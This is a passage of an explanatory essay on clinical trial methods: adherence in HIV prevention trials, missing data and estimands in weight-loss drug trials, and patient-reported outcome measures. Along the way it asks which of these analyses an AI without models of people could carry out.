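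A woman with these motives could get nearly everything she wanted without taking any pills. She learned from the monthly test whether she was infected, and the clinic treated her other illnesses. Celum, Delany-Moretlwe and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking HIV prevention to prepare for oral PrEP implementation* (2015) that frequent testing may even have made participants feel less at risk. In FEM-PrEP, 70% of women said at the start that they had little or no chance of catching HIV in the coming month. About 5% of the women in the trial became infected each year.

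The product itself also put women off. *Women's Experiences with Oral and Vaginal Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* (van der Straten, Stadler and colleagues, 2014) is based on interviews with 102 VOICE participants in Johannesburg during the trial. The women worried about side effects and about partners who objected, and they disliked taking a drug that people associate with having HIV. Few admitted to going without the product for long, though nearly all knew or had heard of other participants who did not use it every day.

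One woman, whom the researchers call Thandi, said in her first interview that she wanted to help the research and protect herself from an unfaithful husband. By her third, she was bored with the tablets, thought they made her heartburn worse, and said she took them in secret because her husband would have forbidden it. She also questioned the point of taking them before anyone had shown that they worked. In her last interview, she admitted she had not taken them for some time.

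Thandi's doubt was reasonable, and the trial's counselors encouraged it by reminding women each month that they might be on a placebo and that nobody knew whether the drug worked. Celum and colleagues contrast this with a British trial, PROUD, in which men who have sex with men received a pill they knew to be active and effective, and infections fell by 86%. The men differed from the VOICE participants in many other ways, so PROUD can't show how much of the gap between the trials was due to that knowledge.

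The researchers had tried to foresee such problems. The FEM-PrEP team did extensive social research in the communities and enrolled only women who could swallow a vitamin tablet about the size of the study pill. Surveys before VOICE indicated that similar women would be willing to use the products. These researchers were experienced and knew far more about the participants' lives than laboratory work could have shown them, but they still failed to predict what the participants would do.

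### Four ways to measure adherence

If the investigators had relied on what participants told them, they would have concluded that PrEP does not work in women. In FEM-PrEP, 95% of participants said they usually or always took the pill, and pill counts suggested they had taken it on 88% of days. At 88% adherence, a pill that prevents 90% of infections should have cut infections by about 79%.

Researchers commonly measure adherence in four ways, and each has a different blind spot.

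| Measure | What it records | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What participants say they took | Doses they claim but did not take |
| Pill count | How many tablets did not come back | Whether anyone swallowed them |
| Electronic cap | When someone opened the bottle | Whether anyone took a tablet out and swallowed it |
| Blood level | How much drug is in the body that day | Doses from weeks earlier, or anything about the placebo group |

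*Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence* (Agot, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) compared both measures with drug levels in 150 FEM-PrEP participants. At 95% of visits, women said they had taken the pill on at least six of the past seven days, but the drug levels in their blood matched these reports only 38% of the time. When a pill count implied that a woman had missed no more than one day in four weeks, it matched her drug levels 26% of the time.

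The staff had already tried the usual ways of getting honest answers. Interviewers told women that nobody expected perfect adherence and did not comment on their replies. VOICE also let women enter their answers on a computer instead of telling an interviewer.

These precautions hardly helped. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) examined one visit each for 472 VOICE participants who had received active products. Among the 314 on pills, 94% told the computer that they had taken at least one dose in the past week, but two thirds of those women had no drug in their blood. Adding the interview answers and pill counts barely improved the prediction of who had drug in their blood, which scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 19 women who told the computer they had taken nothing had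 no drug in their blood.

In the later interviews, women who had been in VOICE said they had misreported their use because they did not want to look like bad participants, feared the consequences or wanted to avoid extra counseling. They also said misreporting was easy to get away with. They spoke more openly about missed doses after interviewers showed them their own blood results.

An AI with no model of people could read a blood test without knowing why participants misreport taking their pills, but the results need careful interpretation. Tenofovir's level in blood plasma falls by half about every nine hours, so a woman who takes a pill just before each visit can look adherent, a habit researchers call white-coat adherence. According to Zhang and colleagues, even one pill a week leaves a detectable level at a randomly timed visit 57% of the time, and two pills a week do so 88% of the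 time.

Laboratories can look further back by measuring the form of tenofovir that builds up inside blood cells, whose level takes more than three days to fall by half. These tests showed the FEM-PrEP researchers variation in pill use that a single adherence percentage would hide. *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial* reports that, in the same group of 150 women, 23% rarely or never took the pill, while drug levels in another 60% rose and fell over time.

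### Analyzing only the people who took the drug

Excluding everyone who did not take the drug would bring back confounding. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in the 1960s, shows how badly this can mislead. Its investigators gave men who had survived a heart attack either clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol, or a placebo. After five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate and 20.9% of those on placebo had died, so the drug made almost no difference to mortality.

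In 1980 the investigators published separate results for men who had taken at least 80% of their capsules and men who had taken fewer.

| Deaths within five years | Clofibrate | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least 80% of capsules | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Took less than 80% | 24.6% | 28.3% |

Men who took their capsules regularly had a lower death rate than those who didn't, by 39% in the clofibrate group and 47% in the placebo group. The placebo did nothing for the heart, so the men who took their capsules regularly must have differed from the others in ways that affected survival, and the 39% difference can't be taken as the effect of clofibrate. The investigators adjusted for the many characteristics they had recorded at the start, but this did not explain the gap.

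The same problem appears in the VOICE gel group. Women with tenofovir in their blood at the first quarterly visit later caught HIV at a rate of 1.9 per 100 women per year, compared with 6.1 among women without it. Marrazzo and colleagues adjusted for the traits that predicted both use and infection, and the difference remained. But they cautioned that they had no measure of how often each woman was exposed to HIV, which was probably the most important difference. The gel may have protected the women who used it, but this comparison cannot establish that.

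Analysts can estimate the effect in people who took the drug, without losing the benefit of randomization, by reversing the dilution formula and dividing the difference between the full groups by c. If the running example shows an effect of 0.21 and 70% of the drug group took the drug, the effect in those people is 0.21 / 0.7, or 0.3. This works because chance put about as many would-be takers in the placebo group, even though nobody can identify them. The method needs an accurate value for c and assumes that the drug had no effect on people who skipped it.

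The method cannot make up for too small a trial, because dividing by 0.7 enlarges the typical error by the same factor as the effect. It also estimates a different effect from intention-to-treat analysis, so researchers should choose between the two in advance by defining the trial's estimand, the exact treatment effect it is meant to measure.

### An injection twice a year

Marrazzo and colleagues suggested that products that do not require daily use, such as injections, might suit some women better. A nurse injects lenacapavir, an HIV drug from Gilead, under the skin every 26 weeks, and it keeps working between visits without the patient having to remember a daily dose.

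In *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir or Daily F/TAF for HIV Prevention in Cisgender Women* (2024), Bekker, Das and colleagues compared lenacapavir injections with two daily pills in PURPOSE 1, a trial of 5,338 young women and adolescent girls in South Africa and Uganda. One was the combined pill from the earlier trials, and the other contained a newer form of tenofovir. Women on lenacapavir also got placebo pills, and women on real pills also got placebo injections, so participants could not tell from the routine which drug they were on.

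| PURPOSE 1 | Participants | HIV infections | Infections per 100 women per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir injection | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer daily pill | 2,136 | 39 | 2.0 |
| Older daily pill | 1,068 | 16 | 1.7 |

The investigators had no group on placebo alone, because an effective pill already existed. They tested everyone they screened for HIV and used the results to estimate that women in these communities were catching it at a rate of 2.4 infections per 100 women per year. At that rate, the lenacapavir group would have had more than 40 infections. The infection rate among women given the newer pill was not significantly lower than the background rate, and blood tests again showed low adherence to both pills.

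PURPOSE 1 also tests one of the explanations from the earlier interviews. Every participant received an active drug, and other trials had already shown that the older pill could work. Most women still did not take their pills regularly, so fear of getting a placebo or an unproven drug cannot be the whole reason. Some may have relied on the injection, which they had reason to hope contained an active drug.

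Lenacapavir is a different compound from tenofovir, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of adherence. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that the older pill prevents about 90% of infections in women who take it, so missed doses are the most likely reason for most of the gap. Chemists could solve that problem without knowing why women miss doses. Making one dose last six months depends on solubility, potency and how quickly the body clears the compound, and an AI without models of people could work on that. Researchers still had to learn that daily pills were failing, but the evidence came from blood samples rather than from an understanding of the participants.

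Long-acting drugs are not always possible. A six-month supply has to fit into a small injection, so the compound must be very potent and leave the body slowly. If a patient reacts badly, stopping the injections does not remove the drug already in the body, which stays there for months.

Participants in a trial of an injection still have to agree to join, accept the needle and come back. In PURPOSE 1, 69% of the women on lenacapavir had injection-site reactions such as pain or lumps, though only four stopped the injections because of them. Their exposure to HIV still depended on their partners and on whether they used condoms. But a clinic can tell when a patient misses an injection, unlike a pill, and staff can phone the patient that week.

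## Dropout and missing data

Some participants stop taking the drug before the trial ends, often because it makes them sick or doesn't seem to help. Many still come to the clinic to have their blood pressure measured, and intention-to-treat analysis can use those measurements. Dropout means leaving the trial before staff have measured the outcome, so analysts have to make assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing.

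### Stopping the drug and leaving the study

Many people stop treatment even in trials outside psychiatry. In the dialysis trials that Murali and colleagues reviewed, an average of 33.2% of patients in the drug groups and 28.8% in the control groups stopped the study medication early. The rate in individual trials ranged from zero to about three quarters. Not all of these patients chose to stop, since some had died or received a kidney transplant.

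Far fewer patients left these trials. In the 17 that reported loss to follow-up, the median was 0.8% and the highest was 15.6%. Follow-up was probably easier because most of the patients had to keep coming to a clinic for dialysis, and investigators can find deaths and heart attacks in hospital records.

People stop treatment at similar rates in weight-loss trials. STEP 1 compared weekly injections of semaglutide with a placebo in 1,961 adults. By week 68, about 26% of the semaglutide group and 31% of the placebo group had stopped treatment at least once, according to *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data*.

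*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) cites a review of 100 trials from four leading medical journals, 98 of which reported some departure from the assigned treatment. The paper notes that people often stop the drug and leave the study at the same time, because many trials measure the outcome at the visits where staff provide the treatment. A sponsor can ask people who stop the drug to keep coming for measurements, so that stopping treatment doesn't also mean leaving the study.

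### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Let Y be a participant's final blood pressure and X be everything else the trial has recorded about that participant, such as age, assigned group and earlier readings.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap depends on neither X nor Y. A computer fault that erases one reading in 20 at random would create such gaps. The remaining readings are a random sample of the full set, so the trial loses some power but the gaps don't bias its result.

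Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the observed data but, once those are known, not on the missing value itself. The name is misleading because the missing values can follow a strong pattern. For example, older participants might miss the last visit more often. But among people with the same age, treatment group and earlier readings, those who missed it would have had the same blood pressure, on average, as those who came. Analysts can therefore estimate the missing values from similar people who came.

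Data are missing not at random if the chance that an outcome is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for the recorded data. Suppose a man's blood pressure rises after his last recorded visit, causing headaches that make him quit the trial. His record looks the same as that of a man whose pressure stayed low, so an estimate of his blood pressure based on people with similar records will be too low.

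A trial's data cannot show whether missing readings are missing at random or not at random. Suppose 50 people in the drug group have the same recorded history, and 40 of them come to the last visit, where their blood pressure has fallen by 8 mmHg on average. The other ten may have improved by the same amount, or they may have left because they had not improved at all. The data file is the same in both cases. Analysts can sometimes rule out data missing completely at random, for example by finding that the people who left had worse earlier readings. But no test can distinguish missing at random from not at random without extra assumptions, because the difference depends on readings that were never recorded.

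### A worked example and its tipping point

Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to a drug and 100 to a placebo and measures the change in their symptoms on a scale. Twenty people leave the drug group because of side effects, and the other 80 improve by an average of 10 points. Ten people leave the placebo group because they are not getting better, and the other 90 improve by an average of 6 points.

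Comparing only the people who finished gives a difference of 4 points, but the groups are no longer alike. The drug group has lost the people who could not tolerate the drug, and the placebo group has lost some of the people who were doing worst.

If the people who left gained nothing, the drug group's average is (80 × 10 + 20 × 0) / 100, or 8 points. The placebo group's is (90 × 6 + 10 × 0) / 100, or 5.4 points, so the difference shrinks to 2.6.

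Other assumptions give other answers. If a is the average gain of those who left the drug group and b is the average gain of those who left the placebo group, then

difference = 2.6 + 0.2a − 0.1b

Suppose also that the standard deviation in each full group is 10 points. By the reasoning behind the sample-size formula, the difference then has a typical error of about 1.4 points, so it has to exceed about 2.8 points to be significant.

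| Assumption about the people who left | a | b | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They did as well as those who stayed in their own group | 10 | 6 | 4.0 | Yes |
| They all did as well as those who stayed on placebo | 6 | 6 | 3.2 | Yes |
| They gained nothing | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | No |
| Those who left the drug got worse | −5 | 0 | 1.6 | No |

In a tipping-point analysis, the statistician varies the gains assumed for people who left each group until the trial's conclusion changes. If people who left the placebo group gained 6 points, the drug's benefit is significant only if people who left the drug group gained at least 3.9. If people who left the placebo group gained nothing, those who left the drug group need to have gained at least 0.9. Doctors and regulators then have to judge whether people who quit because of side effects could plausibly have gained that much. A full analysis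 would also allow for uncertainty in the filled-in values, which makes significance a little harder to reach.

This result is fragile. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the difference would need to exceed only about 1.9 points. Even if people who left the placebo group did not improve, those who left the drug group would have to get worse by more than 3 points to overturn the result.

Sponsors often enroll extra people to allow for dropout. In the running example, a sponsor who expects 20% to leave might divide 175 by 0.8 and enroll 219 per group. That replaces the missing people, but if those who leave lose the drug's benefit and the analysis counts them, the average effect also shrinks. The trial then needs 273 per group, the same as with 80% adherence.

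### Estimands and the five strategies

The differences of 4.0 and 2.6 points can both be correct, because they may describe different effects. One might be the effect if nobody had to stop, and the other the effect if people stopped as they did in the trial. Regulators want sponsors to choose between such effects before the trial starts. Their main guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings regulators and the drug industry together to agree on common rules.

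To define the trial's estimand (the exact effect it will estimate), the sponsor has to specify the treatments, the population, the endpoint and the summary that will compare the groups, such as a difference in averages. The sponsor also has to specify how the trial will handle intercurrent events, such as stopping the drug, taking another medicine or dying. These events happen after treatment begins and change what a measurement means or whether it can exist. ICH treats leaving the study as a cause of missing data, not as an intercurrent event. A participant who stops the drug because of nausea and then stops coming to the clinic has both an intercurrent event and missing data.

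The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. The table applies each one to the 20 people in the worked example who stopped the drug because of side effects.

| Strategy | Question it answers | How it treats the 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do people do if they are assigned this drug, whatever they take later? | Staff measure them at the end, like everyone else. |
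| Hypothetical | How would people do if nobody stopped? | Analysts estimate what their results would have been. |
| Composite variable | How many people do well and are able to stay on the drug? | Analysts count them as failures. |
| While on treatment | How do people do for as long as they take the drug? | Analysts use their results up to the day they stopped. |
| Principal stratum | How well does the drug work in people who can tolerate it? | Analysts exclude them, and try to exclude the same kind of people from the placebo group. |

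Intention-to-treat analysis normally follows the treatment policy strategy. For example, according to Dodd and colleagues, the British MRC hypertension trial compared a diuretic, a beta-blocker and a placebo in older patients. Doctors could add a drug if blood pressure stayed high, or switch drugs if the side effects were too bad. The diuretic group had fewer cardiovascular events than the beta-blocker group, but patients who started on the beta-blocker also received extra drugs and withdrew more often. The trial therefore compared two ways of starting treatment, along with everything doctors did afterwards. That is useful to a doctor choosing a first prescription, but it does not establish which compound protects the heart better.

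The usefulness of the hypothetical strategy depends on the situation being imagined. ICH accepts that regulators may want to know how patients would have done if no rescue medicine had been available. It is much more doubtful about asking how patients who stopped because of a bad reaction would have done if they had kept taking the drug, since being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be a bad outcome.

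A composite variable avoids guessing about results after the event, but somebody has to decide how bad the event is, since it would make little sense to count a death and a case of nausea as equal failures. Analysts who use results while on treatment must also check how long people stayed on it, because a drug can look good while people tolerate it even if most of them eventually stop taking it.

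The principal stratum strategy is difficult because nobody can tell which people in the placebo group would have tolerated the drug. In the worked example there are probably about 80 of them, but they are not the same people as the 90 who finished. A trial can sometimes get around this by giving everyone the drug for a few weeks and then randomizing only those who tolerate it.

Dodd and colleagues describe a trial in 450 Indonesian villages that tested whether vitamin A prevented deaths among young children. The distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children who should have received it. Comparing the full groups suggested that vitamin A cut deaths by about 40%. Among children whom the system would reach, the estimated cut was more than 70%. If the unreached children had been at average risk, that estimate would have been only 50% (40% divided by 0.8). The higher estimate implies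 that the unreached fifth would have had more than 40% of the deaths. The unreached families had not chosen to go without the vitamin, but whether a child received it was still closely related to the child's risk of dying.

A trial can use different strategies for different events. In SANAD, which compared epilepsy drugs, patients changed treatment mainly because of side effects or continued seizures. Specialists thought better dosing might have prevented some of the changes due to seizures, but that changes due to side effects were unavoidable. The investigators therefore wanted to estimate the drugs' effects as if no one had changed treatment because of seizures, while keeping the changes due to side effects.

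### One trial, two results

Trial results for survodutide, a weekly injection from Boehringer Ingelheim, show how much the choice of estimand can matter. SYNCHRONIZE-1 randomized 725 adults with obesity, or with overweight and a related illness, to one of two doses or a placebo for 76 weeks. The American Journal of Managed Care's *Survodutide Phase 3 Data Signal Metabolic Gains Beyond Weight Loss* (2026) gives the results for two estimands. The treatment-regimen estimand includes everyone, whether or not they stopped the drug or took others. The efficacy estimand describes what would have happened if everyone had followed the protocol.

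In May 2026, Eli Lilly reported early results for both estimands from the TRIUMPH-1 trial in a press release, *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, delivered powerful weight loss* (2026). The trial of retatrutide, another weekly injection, lasted 80 weeks and had 2,339 participants.

| Average weight loss | Drug | Placebo | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survodutide 6.0 mg, treatment-regimen estimand | 13.0% | 5.4% | 7.6 |
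| Survodutide 6.0 mg, efficacy estimand | 16.6% | 3.2% | 13.4 |
| Retatrutide 12 mg, treatment-regimen estimand | 25.0% | 3.9% | 21.1 |
| Retatrutide 12 mg, efficacy estimand | 28.3% | 2.2% | 26.1 |

In SYNCHRONIZE-1, the difference from placebo was nearly twice as large under the efficacy estimand as under the treatment-regimen estimand. If results varied equally between participants, a trial would need about three times as many people to detect the smaller difference. The choice of estimand also mattered more than chance. The higher-dose group's efficacy result lies well outside the 95% confidence interval for its treatment-regimen result, which *Survodutide substantially reduces weight and liver fat in adults with obesity* (Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, 2026) gives as 11.6% to 14.4%.

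Both groups contributed to the gap. A doctor who discussed the results at the conference put the rate of early stopping at 35% to 40%, according to AJMC. Stomach and bowel problems led 20.2% of the higher-dose group to stop, compared with 2.9% of the placebo group. While still in the trial, more than 16% of the placebo group took a prohibited GLP-1 weight-loss drug, which is in the same broad class as survodutide. The investigators had expected the placebo group to lose 2% to 3% of its weight, but it lost 5.4%. Ania Jastreboff, an obesity researcher at Yale, said participants look for other treatments when they realize they are not losing weight.

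The treatment-regimen result therefore depends on what people could buy outside the trial between 2023 and 2026. A trial of the same molecule in a country without these drugs might have found a larger difference. The efficacy result removes that influence, but it applies to a hypothetical case where the many people who stopped treatment had continued.

The two estimands do not always differ this much. In a 36-week Phase 2b trial of the weight-loss pill aleniglipron, the highest-dose group lost 12.1% of its weight under the efficacy estimand and 11.4% under the treatment-regimen estimand, according to *Oral small molecule GLP-1 receptor agonist aleniglipron*. The gap may be smaller partly because a shorter trial gives people less time to stop taking the drug.

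Mixing estimands can also make trials' results seem inconsistent. *CagriSema versus Semaglutide 2.4 mg monotherapy for weight management in adults* pooled four trials that compared semaglutide with CagriSema, a combination that contains semaglutide. When every trial's result used the same estimand, the share of variation between results that chance could not explain fell from 60% to 33%. These percentages are very imprecise with only four trials, but the drop is in the expected direction.

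Eli Lilly reported a 30.3% average weight loss after 104 weeks on the highest dose of retatrutide. This is close to a completers' result, because the extension that produced it admitted only people who had finished 80 weeks on treatment without stopping or permanently lowering the dose. Participants also needed a starting body mass index of at least 35.

### What the statistician must assume about people who left

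To estimate what would have happened if nobody had stopped treatment, analysts often assume that the data are missing at random. *Efficacy of CagriSema for Reaching Anthropometric Treatment Targets and Cardiometabolic Outcomes* replaces the weights recorded after people stopped CagriSema with estimates based on that assumption. This assumes, in effect, that people who stopped would have done as well, had they continued, as people in the same group with similar earlier weights who did continue.

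This is an assumption about why people stop. It fails if, for example, people stopped because they had given up their diet and the trial's records don't show it. But the calculation doesn't model anyone's motives. It is a regression with a few coefficients, the kind of small model that critics of Kumar and Garrabrant had trouble seeing as dangerous. An AI without models of people could run it, though it would have more trouble noticing that the diet mattered.

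The SANAD analysts had more data because the trial had recorded each patient's seizures, side effects and doses over time. One of their methods gave extra weight to patients who stayed on their drug but resembled those who changed. This method works only if the trial measured everything that influenced both the change and the outcome. Specialists who know why patients and doctors change epilepsy drugs can say what to measure, and the software can run without that knowledge.

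Other assumptions depend more on pharmacology than on behavior. In a trial of survodutide in people with liver disease, the analysts assumed that people in the drug group with missing data had done about as well as the placebo group, according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). That would make sense if the drug's effect disappears after people stop taking it. Under that assumption, weight loss was 8.7% on the drug and 1.4% on placebo. AJMC gives 12.2% and 1.0% for the same trial under the efficacy estimand.

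ICH suggests estimating the results of people who stopped the drug and left the trial using data from people who stopped the drug but kept coming for measurements. This requires no theory of why people stop, but it assumes that the two groups are alike, and those who left may well be sicker or angrier.

A statistician can also avoid assumptions about people entirely by calculating the worst and best cases. Suppose nobody in the worked example can improve or worsen by more than 20 points. In the worst case for the drug, everyone who left the drug group worsened by 20 and everyone who left the placebo group improved by 20, so the difference is −3.4. In the best case it is 8.6. The true difference in this sample must lie between these figures, but the range includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

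The range narrows as dropout falls. Its width is the sum of the two dropout rates multiplied by the full span of possible changes, here 0.3 × 40, or 12 points. If only 5% had left each group and the averages for those who stayed were unchanged, the difference would lie between 1.8 and 5.8 before allowing for chance, so the drug would look better than the placebo whatever had happened to the people who left. In a trial that loses 0.8% of its participants, assumptions about the missing participants would usually make little difference.

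A tipping-point analysis falls between a full model and a worst-case range. Computing the tipping point requires no knowledge of people, but judging whether it is plausible may require some. For a blood-pressure drug, that judgment depends mainly on how quickly pressure rises again after the last tablet, which is a fact about the body. For a weight-loss drug, it also depends on whether people who leave the trial then buy a competing drug.

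The reasons people give for leaving could help with that judgment, but trials often record them badly. Murali and colleagues found one large trial in which 20% of each group had stopped for "other reasons," a category that included patients unwilling to continue. ICH notes that an entry such as "loss to follow-up" may really mean the drug was not working. Even a careful record contains only what participants chose to say, and the women in VOICE had reasons to hide the truth from staff.

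Keeping people in the study would avoid much of this difficulty. ICH encourages sponsors to try, but warns against keeping people on the drug with methods that ordinary care would not use, since the results might then not apply to ordinary patients. So the staff may have to let a participant stop the injections and still persuade her to come back in six months to be weighed.

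## Outcomes that patients report or perform

An endpoint is the measurement by which a trial judges whether a drug works. Some endpoints, such as body weight, require little from participants once they reach the clinic. They stand on a scale, and their opinion of the drug doesn't affect the reading. Other endpoints require participants to walk as far as they can in six minutes or rate how badly their joints hurt. The more an endpoint depends on someone's effort, memory or judgment, the more ways people's behavior can change the result.

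### From a death to a pain score

The table orders common endpoints by how much conduct enters the measurement, starting with the least.

| Endpoint | Example | What the measurement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Lung cancer | Staff find the record. |
| Blood or imaging measure | Average blood sugar in type 2 diabetes | The patient comes in and gives a sample. |
| Event that needs a hospital visit | Admission for heart failure | The patient seeks help and a doctor admits them. |
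| Effort-dependent test | Six-minute walk in lung disease, forced breathing in asthma | The patient understands the instructions and tries hard. |
| Clinician rating | Severity of psoriasis | A clinician examines the skin and judges it. |
| Patient-reported outcome | Pain from endometriosis | The patient notices a feeling, remembers it and rates it. |

Suppose two people with equally severe heart failure wake up short of breath. One goes to the emergency room, where a doctor admits her. The other lives two hours from a hospital, waits, and feels better by evening. A trial that counts hospital admissions would record only the first patient's episode. Randomization spreads cautious and stoical patients evenly between the groups, so these differences mostly add random variation to the results. They would distort the comparison only if people in one group became quicker to seek help than people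 in the other.

The result of a walking or breathing test depends on the patient's heart, lungs and muscles, but also on how hard the patient tries. The FDA's guidance on measuring how patients feel and function, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), warns that people may do better on such tests through practice alone. The expectations of the person running the test can also affect the score.

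A psoriasis rating requires almost nothing of the patient, but it depends on the clinician's judgment. The FDA advises sponsors to train and certify the raters and to keep the same rater for each patient. Where possible, the rater should not know the patient's treatment or which visit it is, because a rater who knows it is the final visit may expect clearer skin.

Small children cannot rate their own symptoms, so someone else has to report on them. The FDA strongly discourages asking a parent how badly a child itches, because the parent would have to guess what the child feels, but it accepts a parent's report of how often the child scratched.

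The table does not rank endpoints by quality. The FDA defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on how a person feels, functions or survives. By that definition, lower blood sugar is valuable only because it improves one of these, while less pain is a benefit in itself.

### Making a questionnaire

A patient-reported outcome comes directly from the patient, with no interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) was the FDA's first detailed account of how it judges these measures. The agency's 2025 guidance is the third of four newer documents. The fourth, on turning scores into endpoints, was released as a draft in April 2023 and was still a draft in April 2026, according to *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026).

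To measure how well people with arthritis can use their hands, a sponsor's researchers begin by asking patients open questions about what the disease stops them from doing. They interview people of different ages and backgrounds, with mild and severe disease, until patients raise no new concerns. In 2009 the FDA declined to recommend a specific number of interviews, because the quality of the interviews and the variety of patients matter more.

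The researchers then turn what they heard into questions, called items. An item should ask whether patients did something, such as buttoning a shirt, and how hard it was. If it asks whether they could do the task, people may say yes about tasks they never attempt. Each item should also ask about only one thing, since a patient who can manage zips but not buttons has no good answer to a question about both. Items that don't apply to most patients make a working drug look weaker, because the drug can't change those patients' answers.

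The choice of answers matters too. If a scale offers two grades of "mild" but only one each of "moderate" and "severe", it pushes people towards the mild end. In 2009 the FDA listed the visual analog scale, on which patients mark a point along a line, among the usual formats. The agency now generally advises against it, partly because the line can have different lengths on different screens and patients leave more answers blank with this format. It suggests words such as "none" and "severe", or numbers from 0 to 10. Researchers test the draft questionnaire by asking patients what each item means to them and how they chose their answer.

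The sponsor next chooses the recall period, the stretch of time each question covers. Patients asked about the past month may answer according to how they feel today, but they may tire of answering every day. In one of the FDA's examples, patients report their worst symptom in the past 24 hours, every day for a week. Patients may fill in a whole week of a home diary in the clinic's waiting room, so the agency also checks what the sponsor did to prevent that.

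Researchers measure a questionnaire's reliability by giving it twice, often a week or two apart, to people whose condition has not changed. The gap has to be long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough for the disease to stay the same. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and it ranges from 0, when the scores are all noise, to 1, when they contain none.

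Researchers also have to decide how large a change matters to a patient. In a big enough trial, a one-point difference on a 100-point scale can be statistically significant even if no patient would notice it. The usual method is to compare scores with an anchor, a measure that is easier to interpret, such as patients' own reports at the end of a study of whether they feel better, worse or the same. If those who feel a little better have gained 8 points on average and those who feel the same have gained 2, a gain of about 8 is a reasonable threshold for calling someone a responder. The FDA also accepts other anchors, such as a 50% drop in the number of incontinence episodes. It treats thresholds based only on the spread of the scores as supporting evidence, because the spread doesn't measure what matters to patients.

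The threshold applies to individuals, but readers can easily misapply it to group averages. If a drug improves three patients in ten by 10 points and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is only 3 points, which falls short of the 8-point threshold even though 30% of patients clearly benefited. The FDA therefore likes to see the percentage of patients in each group who improved by any given amount.

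The FDA has a program through which a sponsor can ask it to approve a measure for general use before any particular trial needs it. At the end of 2025, 42 of the program's 67 projects were for patient-reported measures. The agency aims to complete its three reviews in a total of 19 months. It received only two complete applications in 2025. Reasner and colleagues describe two tools in a related program that use AI to make existing assessments more consistent or more practical.

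Software without models of people could do much of the later work on a questionnaire, since calculating reliability requires only the scores. Finding out what troubles patients requires more than scores, but researchers do it mainly by asking them. Even an expert on human behavior would have to check a draft questionnaire with patients.

### What unreliable scores cost

A questionnaire's reliability, R, is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If those differences have standard deviation s, the scores have variance s²/R and standard deviation s/√R. Random error does not change the average difference between the groups, but it multiplies the effect in standard deviations by √R. The size of the trial depends on that effect, so the required number of people is multiplied by 1/R.

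In the running example, let 0.3 be the effect relative to the real differences between people.

| Reliability | Effect the trial sees (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Power with 175 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 175 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 194 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 250 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 349 | 51% |

Missed doses and unreliable scores compound each other's effect on the required sample size. With 70% adherence and a reliability of 0.7, the trial needs 509 people per group, almost three times the original number.

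Averaging repeated reports recovers much of the loss. If one day's score has a reliability of 0.5, error contributes as much variance as real differences between patients do. Averaging seven days divides the error variance by seven, which raises the reliability to 1 / (1 + 1/7), or 0.875, and cuts the number of patients needed from 349 per group to 200. This assumes that errors on different days are unrelated, which is false if, for example, a patient misunderstands the question in the same way every evening.

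Random error makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, but the FDA considers it unlikely to produce a false one. Expectation is more dangerous because it can push one group's scores in one direction. In 2009 the agency said that trials in which patients know which treatment they are getting are rarely adequate to support claims based on patients' reports.

### How often patients' reports reach the label

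A drug's label officially describes its uses, risks and trial results. *A Review of Patient-Reported Outcome Labeling of FDA-Approved New Drugs (2016-2020)* covers five years of US approvals, and its introduction says that about 20% of new drugs from 2006 to 2015 had patient-reported outcomes on their labels. *Patient-reported outcomes labeling for oncology drugs* gives the newer results by type of disease. In those results, "relies on patients' reports" means that regulators use the reports for a primary or secondary endpoint.

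| US drugs approved 2016–2020 | Labels that include patient-reported outcomes |
|---|---|
| Disease relies on patients' reports | 50.0% |
| Disease does not rely on them | 9.7% |
| Cancer | 3.2% |

Another review, of drugs approved between June 2017 and June 2020, found no area of medicine where the share exceeded 17%. Part of the difference may come from grouping conditions into broad areas. Neurology, for example, includes both migraine, which patients have to describe, and stroke.

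*Inclusion of Health-Related Quality of Life (HRQoL) and Other Patient-Reported Outcomes (PROs)* examined drug labels approved since 2010 for three diseases. All six labels for rheumatoid arthritis cited patients' reports, sometimes within a score that also included a clinician's assessment. The 34 labels for lung cancer rarely did, though the main trials had often collected them. This is probably partly because many cancer trials are not blinded, given the FDA's position on open trials.

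Counting labels therefore understates how often trials ask patients how they feel. According to *New Drug and Biologics Approvals in 2019*, the FDA listed patient experience data as relevant for 39 of the 48 new drugs it approved that year, though that category also includes clinicians' ratings and performance tests. In Europe, a review of 140 non-cancer uses of drugs found patient-reported data in the trials for 98 and statements based on such data in the official product information for 64. Patients' reports were a primary endpoint for 24 of the 140, and all 24 had such a statement.

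European regulators have also been more willing to include these results for cancer drugs. *A Review of Labeling Based on Patient-Reported Outcome Endpoints* reports that they did so for 33% of the new cancer drugs they approved between 2012 and 2016.

### Albuterol and the placebo inhaler

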